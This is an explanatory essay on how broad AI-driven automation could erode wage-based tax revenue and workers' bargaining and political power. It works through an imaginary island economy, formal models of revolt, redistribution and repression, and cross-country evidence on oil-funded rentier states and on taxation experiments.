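# Taxes, Transfers and Human Bargaining Power Under Broad Automation

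## How could automation reduce what workers earn and can demand?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. It predates the power loom, yet most adults in rich countries still live on wages, their own or a relative's. Governments also rely on taxing wages. Economists and AI researchers now ask what would happen to households and governments under transformative AI, meaning machines able to do almost all economically valuable work.

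Most proposed remedies are fiscal. A government could tax something other than work, pay everyone a regular income, or give people shares in the companies that own the machines. Each policy's effects on revenue, household income and political power need separate assessment, because it can succeed on one and fail on another. A tax might raise plenty of money that never reaches ordinary households. A monthly payment might keep every household comfortable but leave people with no way to resist if a later government decides to cut it.

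### A small economy in numbers

An imaginary island produces goods worth 1,000 coins a year, not counting those that replace worn-out machines. Workers receive 600 coins as wages, so the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, is 60%. The other 400 coins go to the owners of machines, land and firms, so the capital share is 40%.

The machines cost 5,000 coins to build, and islanders will put their savings into them only if they expect to earn at least 5% a year before tax at the island's current rates, allowing for risk. This minimum is called the normal return, and here it comes to 250 coins a year. The remaining 150 coins are economic rent, which means any return above the normal one. Of these, 100 go to the family that owns the farmland and 50 to a ferry company with no competitors. The government could take some of the 150 coins without losing the fields or the ferry service,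 but if it took much of the 250, people would stop building machines.

The island's government taxes wages at 25% and all other income at 12.5%, so it collects 150 coins from workers and 50 from owners. It spends some of the 200 on roads and schools. It pays out the rest as transfers, which are payments, such as pensions, for which the recipient supplies nothing in return.

Economists use the term tax incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax, which can differ from who hands over the money. Suppose the government doubles the tax on what machines earn. A return of 5% before tax now leaves owners with less than they require. They can ship their machines to the next island or stop replacing old ones until the remaining machines earn as much after tax as they did before the increase. Workers then have less equipment, so each produces and earns less. Much of the loss therefore falls on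 wages, even though the owners pay the tax. The family with the farmland cannot avoid a tax on its land in this way.

Suppose automation then raises output to 1,500 coins and cuts wages to 300, a labour share of 20%. At the old tax rates, the government collects 75 coins from workers and 150 from owners, 25 more in total than before. But workers' take-home pay has halved from 450 coins to 225, so the government needs another 225 for transfers to make up the difference. Raising the tax on owners from 12.5% to about 29% would cover the remaining 200 coins and still leave owners with 850 after tax, compared with 350 before automation. The island can therefore easily afford to compensate its workers in full. This calculation doesn't show whether owners would really bear the tax, or whether anyone could still make the government levy it.

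### Pay, and two kinds of leverage

Work gives people bargaining power as well as pay. Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused to cooperate. When every worker on the original island goes on strike, the machines stand idle and the owners lose their 400 coins. On an island where machines can do everything workers do, the same strike leaves the owners no worse off, because they lose 300 coins' worth of goods but save 300 coins in wages.

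Workers' leverage does not always match their pay. The engineers who run a national power grid earn a tiny fraction of national income, but they could stop most of it by walking out. Leverage over employers also depends on a worker's other options. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, a report for the news site Axios, quote Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy: "Tighter job markets give workers options." Jared Bernstein (econjared), in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, writes that before 2000 the labour share usually rose as unemployment fell, because workers could push for higher pay. In 2026 the labour share was falling even though unemployment was low.

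Work also gives people leverage over their government. A government is fiscally dependent on its people when it needs the revenue from their work and spending. The island's treasury drew three quarters of its money from wages before automation and a third afterwards, so a population that stopped working, moved away or hid its earnings would have hurt it far more before automation. Governments also need cooperation from clerks, police officers and soldiers, and in formal models of revolt and repression, the outcome depends largely on whether they get it.

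A transfer replaces the pay. It does nothing directly to restore an employer's or a government's need for the person who receives it.

### Why more machines have meant higher wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, since the rich save more of their income and earn better returns on it. Most economists thought Piketty had the history wrong. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why with the example of a workshop. A workshop with plenty of hammers and few workers gains little from another hammer, but it will pay well for another worker. Each time the rich saved and built more equipment, they lowered the return on equipment and raised wages, which kept wealth from concentrating without limit.

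How strongly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap machines for workers when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is one half. Suppose the islanders double their stock of machines, and count all 400 coins of owners' income as machine earnings to keep the sum simple. With an elasticity of one half, the ratio of wages to a machine's earnings has to quadruple before firms will use all the machines, and the capital share falls from 40% to 25%. With an elasticity of two, the ratio rises by a factor of only about 1.4, and the capital share rises to about 49%. When the elasticity is below one, capital and labour are gross complements, and accumulating capital raises labour's share of income. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes,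 so accumulating either one raises its own share.

The evidence that capital and labour have been complements in the past is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which robustly found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.

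AI could push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one by supplying labour as well as tools, but it might not. If people remain necessary for some important goods and services, Trammell and Patel expect demand for their work to rise sharply as everything else gets cheap, and the labour share could then increase.

Pay can rise even as labour's share falls. With an elasticity of two, the islanders still earn more coins when the machines double, because each worker has more to work with. But wages can fall when machines take over tasks that people used to do. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) models this with households that build up fortunes and sometimes lose them. In the model, people supply more savings only if returns go up, so when automation increases the demand for capital, owners collect a permanently higher return. The higher cost of capital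 limits how much firms invest, and displaced workers' pay can stagnate or fall even in the long run. Applied to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, the model produces lower real wages at the bottom and middle of the distribution and about 75% of the measured rise in income inequality at the top. The 75% figure warrants some caution because the paper sets the amount of automation to match the whole decline in labour's share of GDP, which assumes that automation caused all of it.

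### How far could the labour share fall?

Trammell and Patel think workers' share of income would fall to zero under full automation. By "full automation" they mean that every good and service either can be automated or has a close substitute that can, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and even earn high wages. But robots would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income paid to their owners would rise to 100%.

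The effect on households depends on who owns the robots. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income went to owners of capital, and all Americans held their wealth in the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

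They expect worse than 0.75, because people do not all hold the same mix of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building or running robots. Company shares would gain value, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded stock, and the bottom half own 1%. The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of household finances found that wealth overall was similarly concentrated, with nearly three quarters held by the top tenth and about 2% by the bottom half, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), which reports on a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr.

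In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income a great deal, but denies that this would bring it to 100%. He argues that the share could reach 100% only if machines became perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in the economy at which people have a comparative advantage, or if capital grew without bound and its income dwarfed wages that remained above zero.

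A worker whom a robot can replace perfectly can still find work by accepting a wage equal to the robot's rental price. That wage approaches zero only once robots are very cheap, and labour's share of income vanishes only once robots are very numerous. Albrecht says perfect substitution makes labour worthless at once, however much capital exists, but this would take a lot of capital accumulation.

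So the argument depends on whether capital keeps accumulating. Savers build another machine only if its return meets a hurdle rate, which covers the machine's loss of value plus a reward for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward at 3% to 5% a year. The loss of value could be far larger for AI hardware, since each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete, and Albrecht considers 30% a year plausible. The hurdle rate is then about 33%, so a machine has to earn back its price roughly every three years. Capital can grow without bound only if the next machine always meets that rate, no matter how many already exist. If shortages of land, energy or demand push returns below it, accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%. Rapid progress makes machines good substitutes for people, but it also raises the hurdle rate by making them obsolete faster.

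A robot factory that could copy itself within a year would clear a 33% hurdle, and Trammell and Patel do expect returns many times higher than today's. They make a strong case for a long boom, but capital's share of income would reach exactly one only if the boom lasted forever, and their case for that is weaker. Albrecht, who also disputes their recommendation of heavy taxes on capital, offers a correction that matters for policy because an economy with a labour share of 25% still has wages to tax and jobs to subsidise. Even so, a fall from 60% to 25% would wreck a tax system built on wages, and workers could lose their leverage over employers well before wages disappeared.

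In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the exchange beside the point because Trammell and Patel assume, mostly without saying so, that humans will keep owning the capital and that someone will keep enforcing their property rights. He doubts both assumptions. The rich world they describe could support everyone with a very small tax, but he calls that support "charity" once the people who own no capital have no leverage.

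### The United States in late 2026

The labour share of output in businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Commerce Department data put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half by this measure, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

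AI cannot explain most of this decline, because most of it happened before AI was in wide use. On a measure that Haver Analytics, a data company, adjusts for taxes on production, the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. Barr said that the decline had become particularly steep over the past year, which is consistent with an effect of AI. Barr also listed the explanations that researchers favour: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power. These are hard to separate, since a firm that can automate a job can also more easily refuse a raise.

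The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research groups, found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown report that the gap comes from firms not hiring rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. AI is a possible cause, but the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring spree, and a shortfall of under 5% from the pre-2020 trend could have several causes at once.

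Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate from 2023 data that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and the individual income tax about 49%, though roughly a fifth of that income tax falls on business and investment income. Payroll taxes and the rest of the income tax add up to three quarters only if tax on retirement income counts as tax on labour. Counting it that way is reasonable, since pensions are largely deferred wages. It also means that some of this revenue would continue for a while after the jobs had gone, though most of it would not.

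## Why might people lose political influence if their work is not needed?

Rulers have practical reasons to treat people well. A government that depends on taxes gains from schools that make taxpayers more productive, and a government that may have to fight a war needs healthy, loyal soldiers. Workers who can stop production or bring down a government can also demand votes and pensions that rulers would rather not grant.

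Automation could weaken each of these reasons. Strikes and workers' taxes would matter less, as they did on the automated island. If machines can also police and fight, a government no longer has to worry that its police and soldiers will refuse orders. Citizens might still have their rights and payments, but their rulers would have lost the selfish reasons for providing them.

### Why elites gave people the vote

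During the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to people who had never had it, and unprecedented redistribution followed. The elites who agreed to extend the vote could expect to pay for that redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites agreed in order to prevent a revolution.

An elite that feared revolution could have handed out money instead of extending the vote, but everyone knew it could stop paying once the unrest ended. The poor cannot threaten revolution all the time. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat is greatest when people have little to lose by revolting, for example in a recession. People who could win a revolution now therefore have little reason to give it up for a promise of future payments. This is a commitment problem, which arises when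 a promise is hard to believe because the person making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Giving people the vote solves the problem because the poor can then set taxes themselves, even when there is no unrest.

The historical evidence for this theory is suggestive. Revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany in 1848, and democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The article adds that in most cases there were also large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. Some people probably got the vote because rulers feared revolution, but it is hard to tell how often that was the main reason.

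### The intelligence curse

In 2025, the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the AI version of this worry the "intelligence curse". They modelled it on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resources or assets and little from taxing their populations.

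Drago and Laine expect AI to put governments and companies in a similar position. A technology company pays high salaries and provides free meals because its engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. A state builds schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Once AI does the work, neither kind of spending earns a return. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have less reason to fund schools. Drago and Laine think the curse could be worse than the oil curse, since oil runs out and the oil industry still needs some people.

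Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme case. Even feudal lords depended on the peasants who grew their food. A family that owns a car factory today depends on workers and customers, and it pays several kinds of tax when it sells cars and spends the proceeds. With capable enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its rooms. The family would then buy and sell almost nothing, so there would be few transactions to tax. Carvalho concludes that such elites would have no incentive to support a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or work requirement. He calls this scenario a tail risk rather than a forecast.

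Carvalho also describes a more ordinary danger. As income tax revenue falls, the government would have to make a deal with AI companies to replace it, and the companies would gain a say in what the government pays for. The government would then depend on a few firms for revenue, rather than on its people.

These arguments show that rulers could lose one motive for looking after people, but they might have others. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on their pensions, largely because retired people vote and workers expect to retire. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, as they did in oil-rich Norway, and consider democracy a likely precondition. Much therefore depends on whether the owners of the machines would interfere with democracy.

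### A model of revolt

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) study this question with a formal model in *Automation and Repression*. In the model, either machines or workers can do each of the many tasks in production. Some people own the machines, and everyone else lives on wages. Some of the workers then get a chance to revolt, and if they succeed, the owners lose everything.

Each worker decides whether to join the revolt. A worker who joins gives up the wage w and also loses c, whether or not the revolt succeeds. If it succeeds, each worker who joined gains b, which is the satisfaction of having been part of a winning movement, not a share of the loot.

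| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Worker joins | b − c | −c |
| Worker stays out | w | w |

The regime has a strength between 0 and 1, and the revolt succeeds if at least that fraction of workers joins. For example, a regime of strength 0.4 falls if at least 40% join. Nobody wants to revolt alone, so each worker has to guess what the others will do.

Economists call the version of this problem used here a global game. Workers do not know the regime's exact strength. Each gets a slightly inaccurate impression of it and joins if the regime looks weak enough. Consider a worker whose impression falls exactly at the cut-off between joining and staying out. This worker cannot tell whether most others have a more or less favourable impression, and so treats every turnout from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If θ* is the strength of the strongest regime that a revolt can topple,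 the worker puts the chance of success at 1 − θ*. Joining is then worth (1 − θ*)b − c on average, and staying out is worth w. At the cut-off these are equal, which gives:

θ* = 1 − (w + c)/b

The revolt topples every regime up to this strength. A lower wage raises θ*, because workers have less to lose.

Suppose the imaginary island described earlier has 100 workers, who each earn 6 coins before automation. Let the cost of joining a revolt be 2 coins and the benefit of success be 16. Then θ* is 1 − (6 + 2)/16, or 0.5. If the regime's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a revolt succeeds half the time. Automation cuts the wage to 3 coins, which raises θ* to about 0.69.

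But Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that b rises in proportion to owners' income per worker. On the island, that income triples from 4 coins to 12, so b rises from 16 to 48 and θ* reaches about 0.90. This assumption matters because when firms in the model choose freely how much to automate, wages do not fall as machines accumulate. Revolt then becomes more likely only because the owners get richer.

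The model does not include strikes. The potential rebels are a small part of the workforce, and production continues without them. The model therefore leaves out the leverage that workers lose when machines can replace them, and any danger it shows would be in addition to that loss.

### Pay people off or hold them down

Each firm automates without considering that doing so makes revolt slightly more likely for everyone. Owners as a group would want someone to account for this risk, so Acemoglu and colleagues introduce a "capitalist state", a government that acts only in the owners' interest. It can limit automation, repress workers, or provide them with public goods.

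If the regime can only limit automation, it acts as if it were trying to maximize total wages. Ignoring what people directly lose by joining a revolt, the regime's chance of survival is proportional to wages divided by owners' income. The owners' expected payoff is this chance multiplied by their income, so their income cancels out and the payoff is proportional to wages. Some rulers have made similar choices. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but refused to use it, because he had to let the poor earn their food.

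The other two policies let owners automate more. Under redistribution, the state taxes all income at one rate and spends the money on public goods, which workers lose if they revolt. Under repression, it spends a fixed share of output on suppressing revolts, so a revolt has only a small chance of succeeding.

The island example shows how automation changes the comparison. Suppose a coin spent on public goods is worth three coins of wages to workers, repression costs 20% of output, and a revolt under repression succeeds 5% of the time. The cost of joining a revolt is now zero, as in this part of the paper. The best tax rate for owners is then (3 − 2s)/(6 − 2s), where s is the labour share.

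| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output (coins) | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Owners' income before tax | 400 | 1,200 |
| Redistribution: tax rate | 37.5% | 46% |
| Redistribution: chance the regime survives | 94% | 47% |
| Redistribution: owners' expected income | 234 | 301 |
| Repression: cost | 200 | 300 |
| Repression: chance the regime survives | 95% | 95% |
| Repression: owners' expected income | 190 | 855 |

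Owners do better by redistributing before automation, but far better by repressing after it. Redistribution becomes more expensive, and it also works less well because workers would lose less in wages by revolting and gain more from overthrowing richer owners. Repression still costs 20% of output, but that is now a quarter of the owners' income instead of half. The table holds the amount of automation fixed. In the full model, the state also chooses how much to automate, and it automates more when it represses because it no longer has to worry about provoking workers.

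A stronger threat of revolt can also favour repression. If b were twice as large before automation, redistribution would give the regime only a 47% chance of survival and the owners an expected income of 117 coins. Repression would still bring them 190, so workers who are angrier but no harder to suppress would get less. The capitalist state in the new model cannot offer anyone the vote, which may explain why this result seems to clash with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that fear of revolution won people the vote.

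### The long run, and coups

As owners save and build more machines, the model economy moves towards repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very costly. It may start with repression, or it may redistribute for a while and switch once there are enough machines. If capital stops accumulating early, as Albrecht thinks it might, owners may never switch to repression.

Firms can also invent new tasks for people to do, which has historically protected wages. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this possibility does not change the state's choice between redistribution and repression. The state picks the number of tasks that maximises output and then faces the same choice.

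Owners prefer redistribution to repression if repression is expensive or unreliable enough, if workers value public goods highly enough, or if the threat is weak. These conditions are hard to meet. On the automated island, repression would have to cost about 59% of output, or fail about two times in three, before owners preferred to redistribute. At full automation, redistribution takes half of the owners' income, so they can prefer it permanently only if repression costs them roughly half of output or more. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude threats so weak that public goods could remove the danger entirely. In those cases, redistribution could be cheaper than repression, but it might also be small, since owners would need to give up less as the threat faded.

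Finally, the paper considers a society that starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and set the highest tax they can collect. Owners can pay for a coup and then repress everyone else. Under full automation, and with the island's costs, owners would overthrow any democracy able to tax them at more than 24%. Compensating the island's workers in full required a tax of about 29%. If the model is right, owners may have a reason to end a democracy that can tax them enough to replace lost wages.

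### Does the state work for owners?

The most important assumption is that the state acts for the owners, or that the owners can seize the state together. Roy and Saha assume instead, in *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (2025), that two parties compete for workers' votes by promising to limit automation and share out its gains. When automation is highly productive, the winning policy is to automate as much as possible and give the entire surplus to the working population. Under this policy, every worker could lose their job, but most expect to earn more than before.

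When automation is less productive, voters restrict it to protect skilled workers, including the median voter, and give nothing to the less skilled workers who lose their jobs. This suggests that a democracy might handle the automation of nearly everything better than the automation of a few jobs, because a majority would need compensation if nearly everything were automated. But automation might not get that far everywhere. Roy and Saha's *Electoral politics over automation in a dual economy* considers a developing country where people who lose jobs in modern industries move into poorer ones and push down wages there. If the poorer sector is large, voters resist automation completely.

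Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, compare how much automation different political systems produce. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, a system of one person, one vote produces less automation than the market would. A system of one dollar, one vote may produce too much. In a version of their model fitted to US data, changing the political system has a large effect on the labour share.

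So the forecast of repression depends heavily on who controls the government before automation is complete. Real governments fall somewhere between these models. Owners could also keep taxes low without a coup, through lobbying, campaign contributions and other forms of capture, which Acemoglu and colleagues mention but leave out of their analysis. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* treats capture as a current concern, since AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to influence their regulators. Under such capture, people could keep the vote and still lose much of their influence.

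### Does repression have a fixed cost?

The result also depends on repression costing the same share of output however much the economy automates. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a state needs an army and security forces in any case, and that these must be trained and willing to act against protesters. Securing their willingness could cost more than training them, because soldiers have relatives among the protesters and may refuse orders to shoot.

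AI could remove this difficulty. The political scientist Carles Boix expects it to strengthen governments' ability to monitor and repress people. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the technology reduced unrest. Carvalho therefore expects revolt to become less of a threat, whereas in the model automation makes it a greater threat. But cheaper surveillance also makes repression more attractive in the model. The two accounts therefore differ on how dangerous an unemployed population would be, but both imply that its rulers might not have to give it much.

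Governments have responded with compensation as well as repression, and history does not show that repression is the usual response. When miners in Mexico feared that machines would replace them, the state repressed them. The US authorities compensated miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil used both repression and redistribution during land protests in the 1990s. All of these governments still needed workers, which limits what we can learn from them about a fully automated economy. Acemoglu and colleagues call for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics, which their model does not provide.

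### Influence that does not come from work

Trammell and Patel argue that democracy could survive even if labour loses its value. They write that power may lie in "being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction". People whose work is no longer needed could still have the power to destroy, and AI may even spread that power more widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to engineer. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid would be committing a crime, but they point out that this is a fact about law, not technology. They hope for a system in which people can cause enough disruption to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to devastate the world.

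The revolt model suggests, however, that an ability to disrupt helps people only if it survives repression. If it merely frightens owners, it gives them a stronger reason to pay for surveillance and guards. Biological weapons are a particularly bad source of leverage, since almost everyone, including most people without jobs, would support strict policing to prevent their use. Refusal by soldiers or power-station engineers to carry out orders is far safer and harder to suppress, but it works only while someone still needs their work.

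Trammell and Patel's better argument is that people can deliberately preserve democracy even if work no longer gives them political power. When their jobs stopped keeping them fit, people could go to the gym instead of returning to the fields. As long as democracy lasts, Trammell and Patel expect automation to make redistribution easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

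Carvalho would have regulators judge mergers by how much of the economy they put under one person's or company's control, as well as by their effect on prices. He would also choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and juries, so that AI companies could not influence them through campaign donations. He would have countries outside the United States build their own AI systems, partly so that they still had companies at home to tax. All three proposals need a functioning government to adopt and enforce them, so they have a much better chance while that government still depends on its citizens.

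## Do governments that do not need taxpayers treat citizens worse?

Several governments have funded themselves mainly from oil for decades. They are the closest available test of whether rulers treat people worse when they don't need tax revenue, since no government has yet lived off machines that do everyone's work. Drago and Laine modelled the intelligence curse on these oil states. Political scientists have compared them with other countries, and have also run experiments that tax some people and not others to see whether taxpayers watch their government more closely.

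### What oil money could do to politics

Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, when he used it for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states where the rents go directly to the government and only a few people work to produce them. Oil rents fit this description well. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have all at times drawn more than half of their government revenue from oil.

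In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) separates several ways in which oil income might keep a government undemocratic. One, described by Giacomo Luciani, is that a government with enough oil money taxes its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in government. The idea comes from the history of early modern England and France, where kings who tried to raise taxes met demands for representation.

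Governments can also spend oil money on patronage, meaning jobs and benefits that buy political support, or on soldiers and police. Case studies describe Saudi rulers using spending programmes to reduce pressure for democracy. The government of the Republic of Congo used money from an oil boom in the 1990s to build up the army and train a special presidential guard.

Another mechanism depends less on what the government does than on the jobs people have. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic growth leads to democracy partly because it moves people into specialised jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and acquire skills that give them bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without creating many such jobs. AI could do the same, and it could also remove these jobs from countries that already have them.

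Patronage works by giving people something, so citizens of a rentier state may live well under a ruler who refuses to hold elections.

Not everyone accepts the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found that harsh taxation there had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He compared each country's score with its oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, adjusting for its income, its previous score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people and yield little rent, had no such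 effect.

Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of discovering a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year in a country of 20 million people. Within five years, the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its initial income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

The evidence on mechanisms was weaker. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, adjusting for taxes should make the apparent effect of oil smaller, and it did so by 17%. Adjusting for government spending reduced the effect by 7%, and adjusting for military spending by 6%, so each mechanism left most of the effect unexplained. Causation could also run from democracy to taxes. Ross dismisses this possibility because taxes are unpopular and elected governments should want to avoid them. But democracy could raise taxes if people are more willing to pay a government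 they chose.

A more basic problem with comparing countries is that oil and bad government can occur together without oil being the cause. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil. Bad government may also make a country depend on oil, because few other industries survive there.

Country fixed effects deal with part of this problem. They give each country its own baseline, which accounts for everything about it that never changes, such as its geography or colonial past. Researchers can then test whether a country becomes less democratic than its own baseline when it has more oil income. Ross mentions in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects. But this was a weak test, because many countries' oil wealth and political systems changed little in 27 years.

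Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, assembled data going back to 1800 to have more changes to learn from. Using fixed effects, they found no evidence that oil or other resources made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries one at a time. Only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

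This method assumes that oil had the same political effect throughout the two centuries. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argue that it did not. No country produced any oil before 1860, and only four produced more than $100 worth per person in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

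Andersen and Ross compare how often countries became democratic before and after this change. The table shows the annual chance of a transition to democracy, with oil income in 2007 dollars.

| Annual oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| More than $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| More than $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a country's chance of becoming democratic. At the rates seen after 1980, a country with little or no oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic over twenty years, compared with 27% for a country with more than $100 of oil per person and 14% for one with more than $500.

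The same break appears when Andersen and Ross use fixed effects, though the size of the effect depends on which year they choose for the break. About $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. They also point out a flaw in the study of 53 countries, which looked only at oil states and so had no control group. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so much faster.

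Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because a theory about governments funded by oil cannot be tested on decades in which they received little oil money. The evidence for the break is stronger than the evidence for their explanation, and they say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused it. Democracy also spread through Eastern Europe and much of Latin America after 1980, whereas ten of the fifteen most oil-dependent states were in the Middle East. Andersen and Ross's regressions adjust for how far democracy had spread in each region, but the rates in the table do not.

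Latin America fits the theory poorly. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. One possible reason is that a government with oil can pay for popular programmes without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. This would do little to protect citizens in an automated economy, where most revenue would come from the rich, who would own the machines.

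Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Andersen and Ross add that oil income has had no average effect on countries that were already democracies, so it has not generally helped anyone to overthrow a democracy.

### Do taxpayers keep a closer watch?

Researchers cannot randomly assign oil wealth, but by choosing at random whom to tax, they can test one part of the theory, the claim that people who pay tax demand more from their government.

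Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a poor farming district on the Indonesian island of Java that was expecting income from a nearby oil and gas field. Canvassers visited people at home and paid each of them about a dollar for taking part. People in the tax group received an extra 40 cents, which the canvasser then took back as a pretend tax for the district government, so they kept the same amount as people in the windfall group. The canvasser also told the tax group that taxes made up 40% of the district's revenue, and told the windfall group that 80% came from natural resources, central government transfers and similar sources.

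The tax made people somewhat more watchful. In the tax group, 81% wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76% in the windfall group. Everyone could also walk to a mailbox, which took about ten minutes on average, and return a postcard saying that they were satisfied or asking the government to do a better job. The tax did not change how many people returned the card, but among people who knew nothing new about the district's spending, it raised complaints, net of expressions of satisfaction, by 6 percentage points.

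Canvassers told half of each group how the district spent its budget. People had guessed that about 55% went on services and programmes for citizens, but the figure was 30%. Learning this raised dissatisfaction with the budget by about 34 points, whether or not people had paid the tax. In the windfall group, it also raised the balance of complaints on the postcards by 7 points, about as much as the tax had among people who were not told. Evidently, people object to the waste of public money when they are told about it, even if they did not pay it in.

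Other researchers have since rerun Paler's analysis with the original data and code. They reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an atlas of replications. This checks the calculations, but repeating the experiment elsewhere could still give a different result.

A pretend tax of 40 cents may not tell us much about real taxes. In 2016, the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tried to extend its property tax to people who had never paid it. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied the campaign, which sent tax collectors to a random selection of 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, which meant attending a government town hall meeting or submitting an evaluation of the government, rose by about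 5 percentage points, or 31%.

Weigel reports that taking part cost these poor residents, on average, about a day's household income. People in taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater responsibility to provide public goods.

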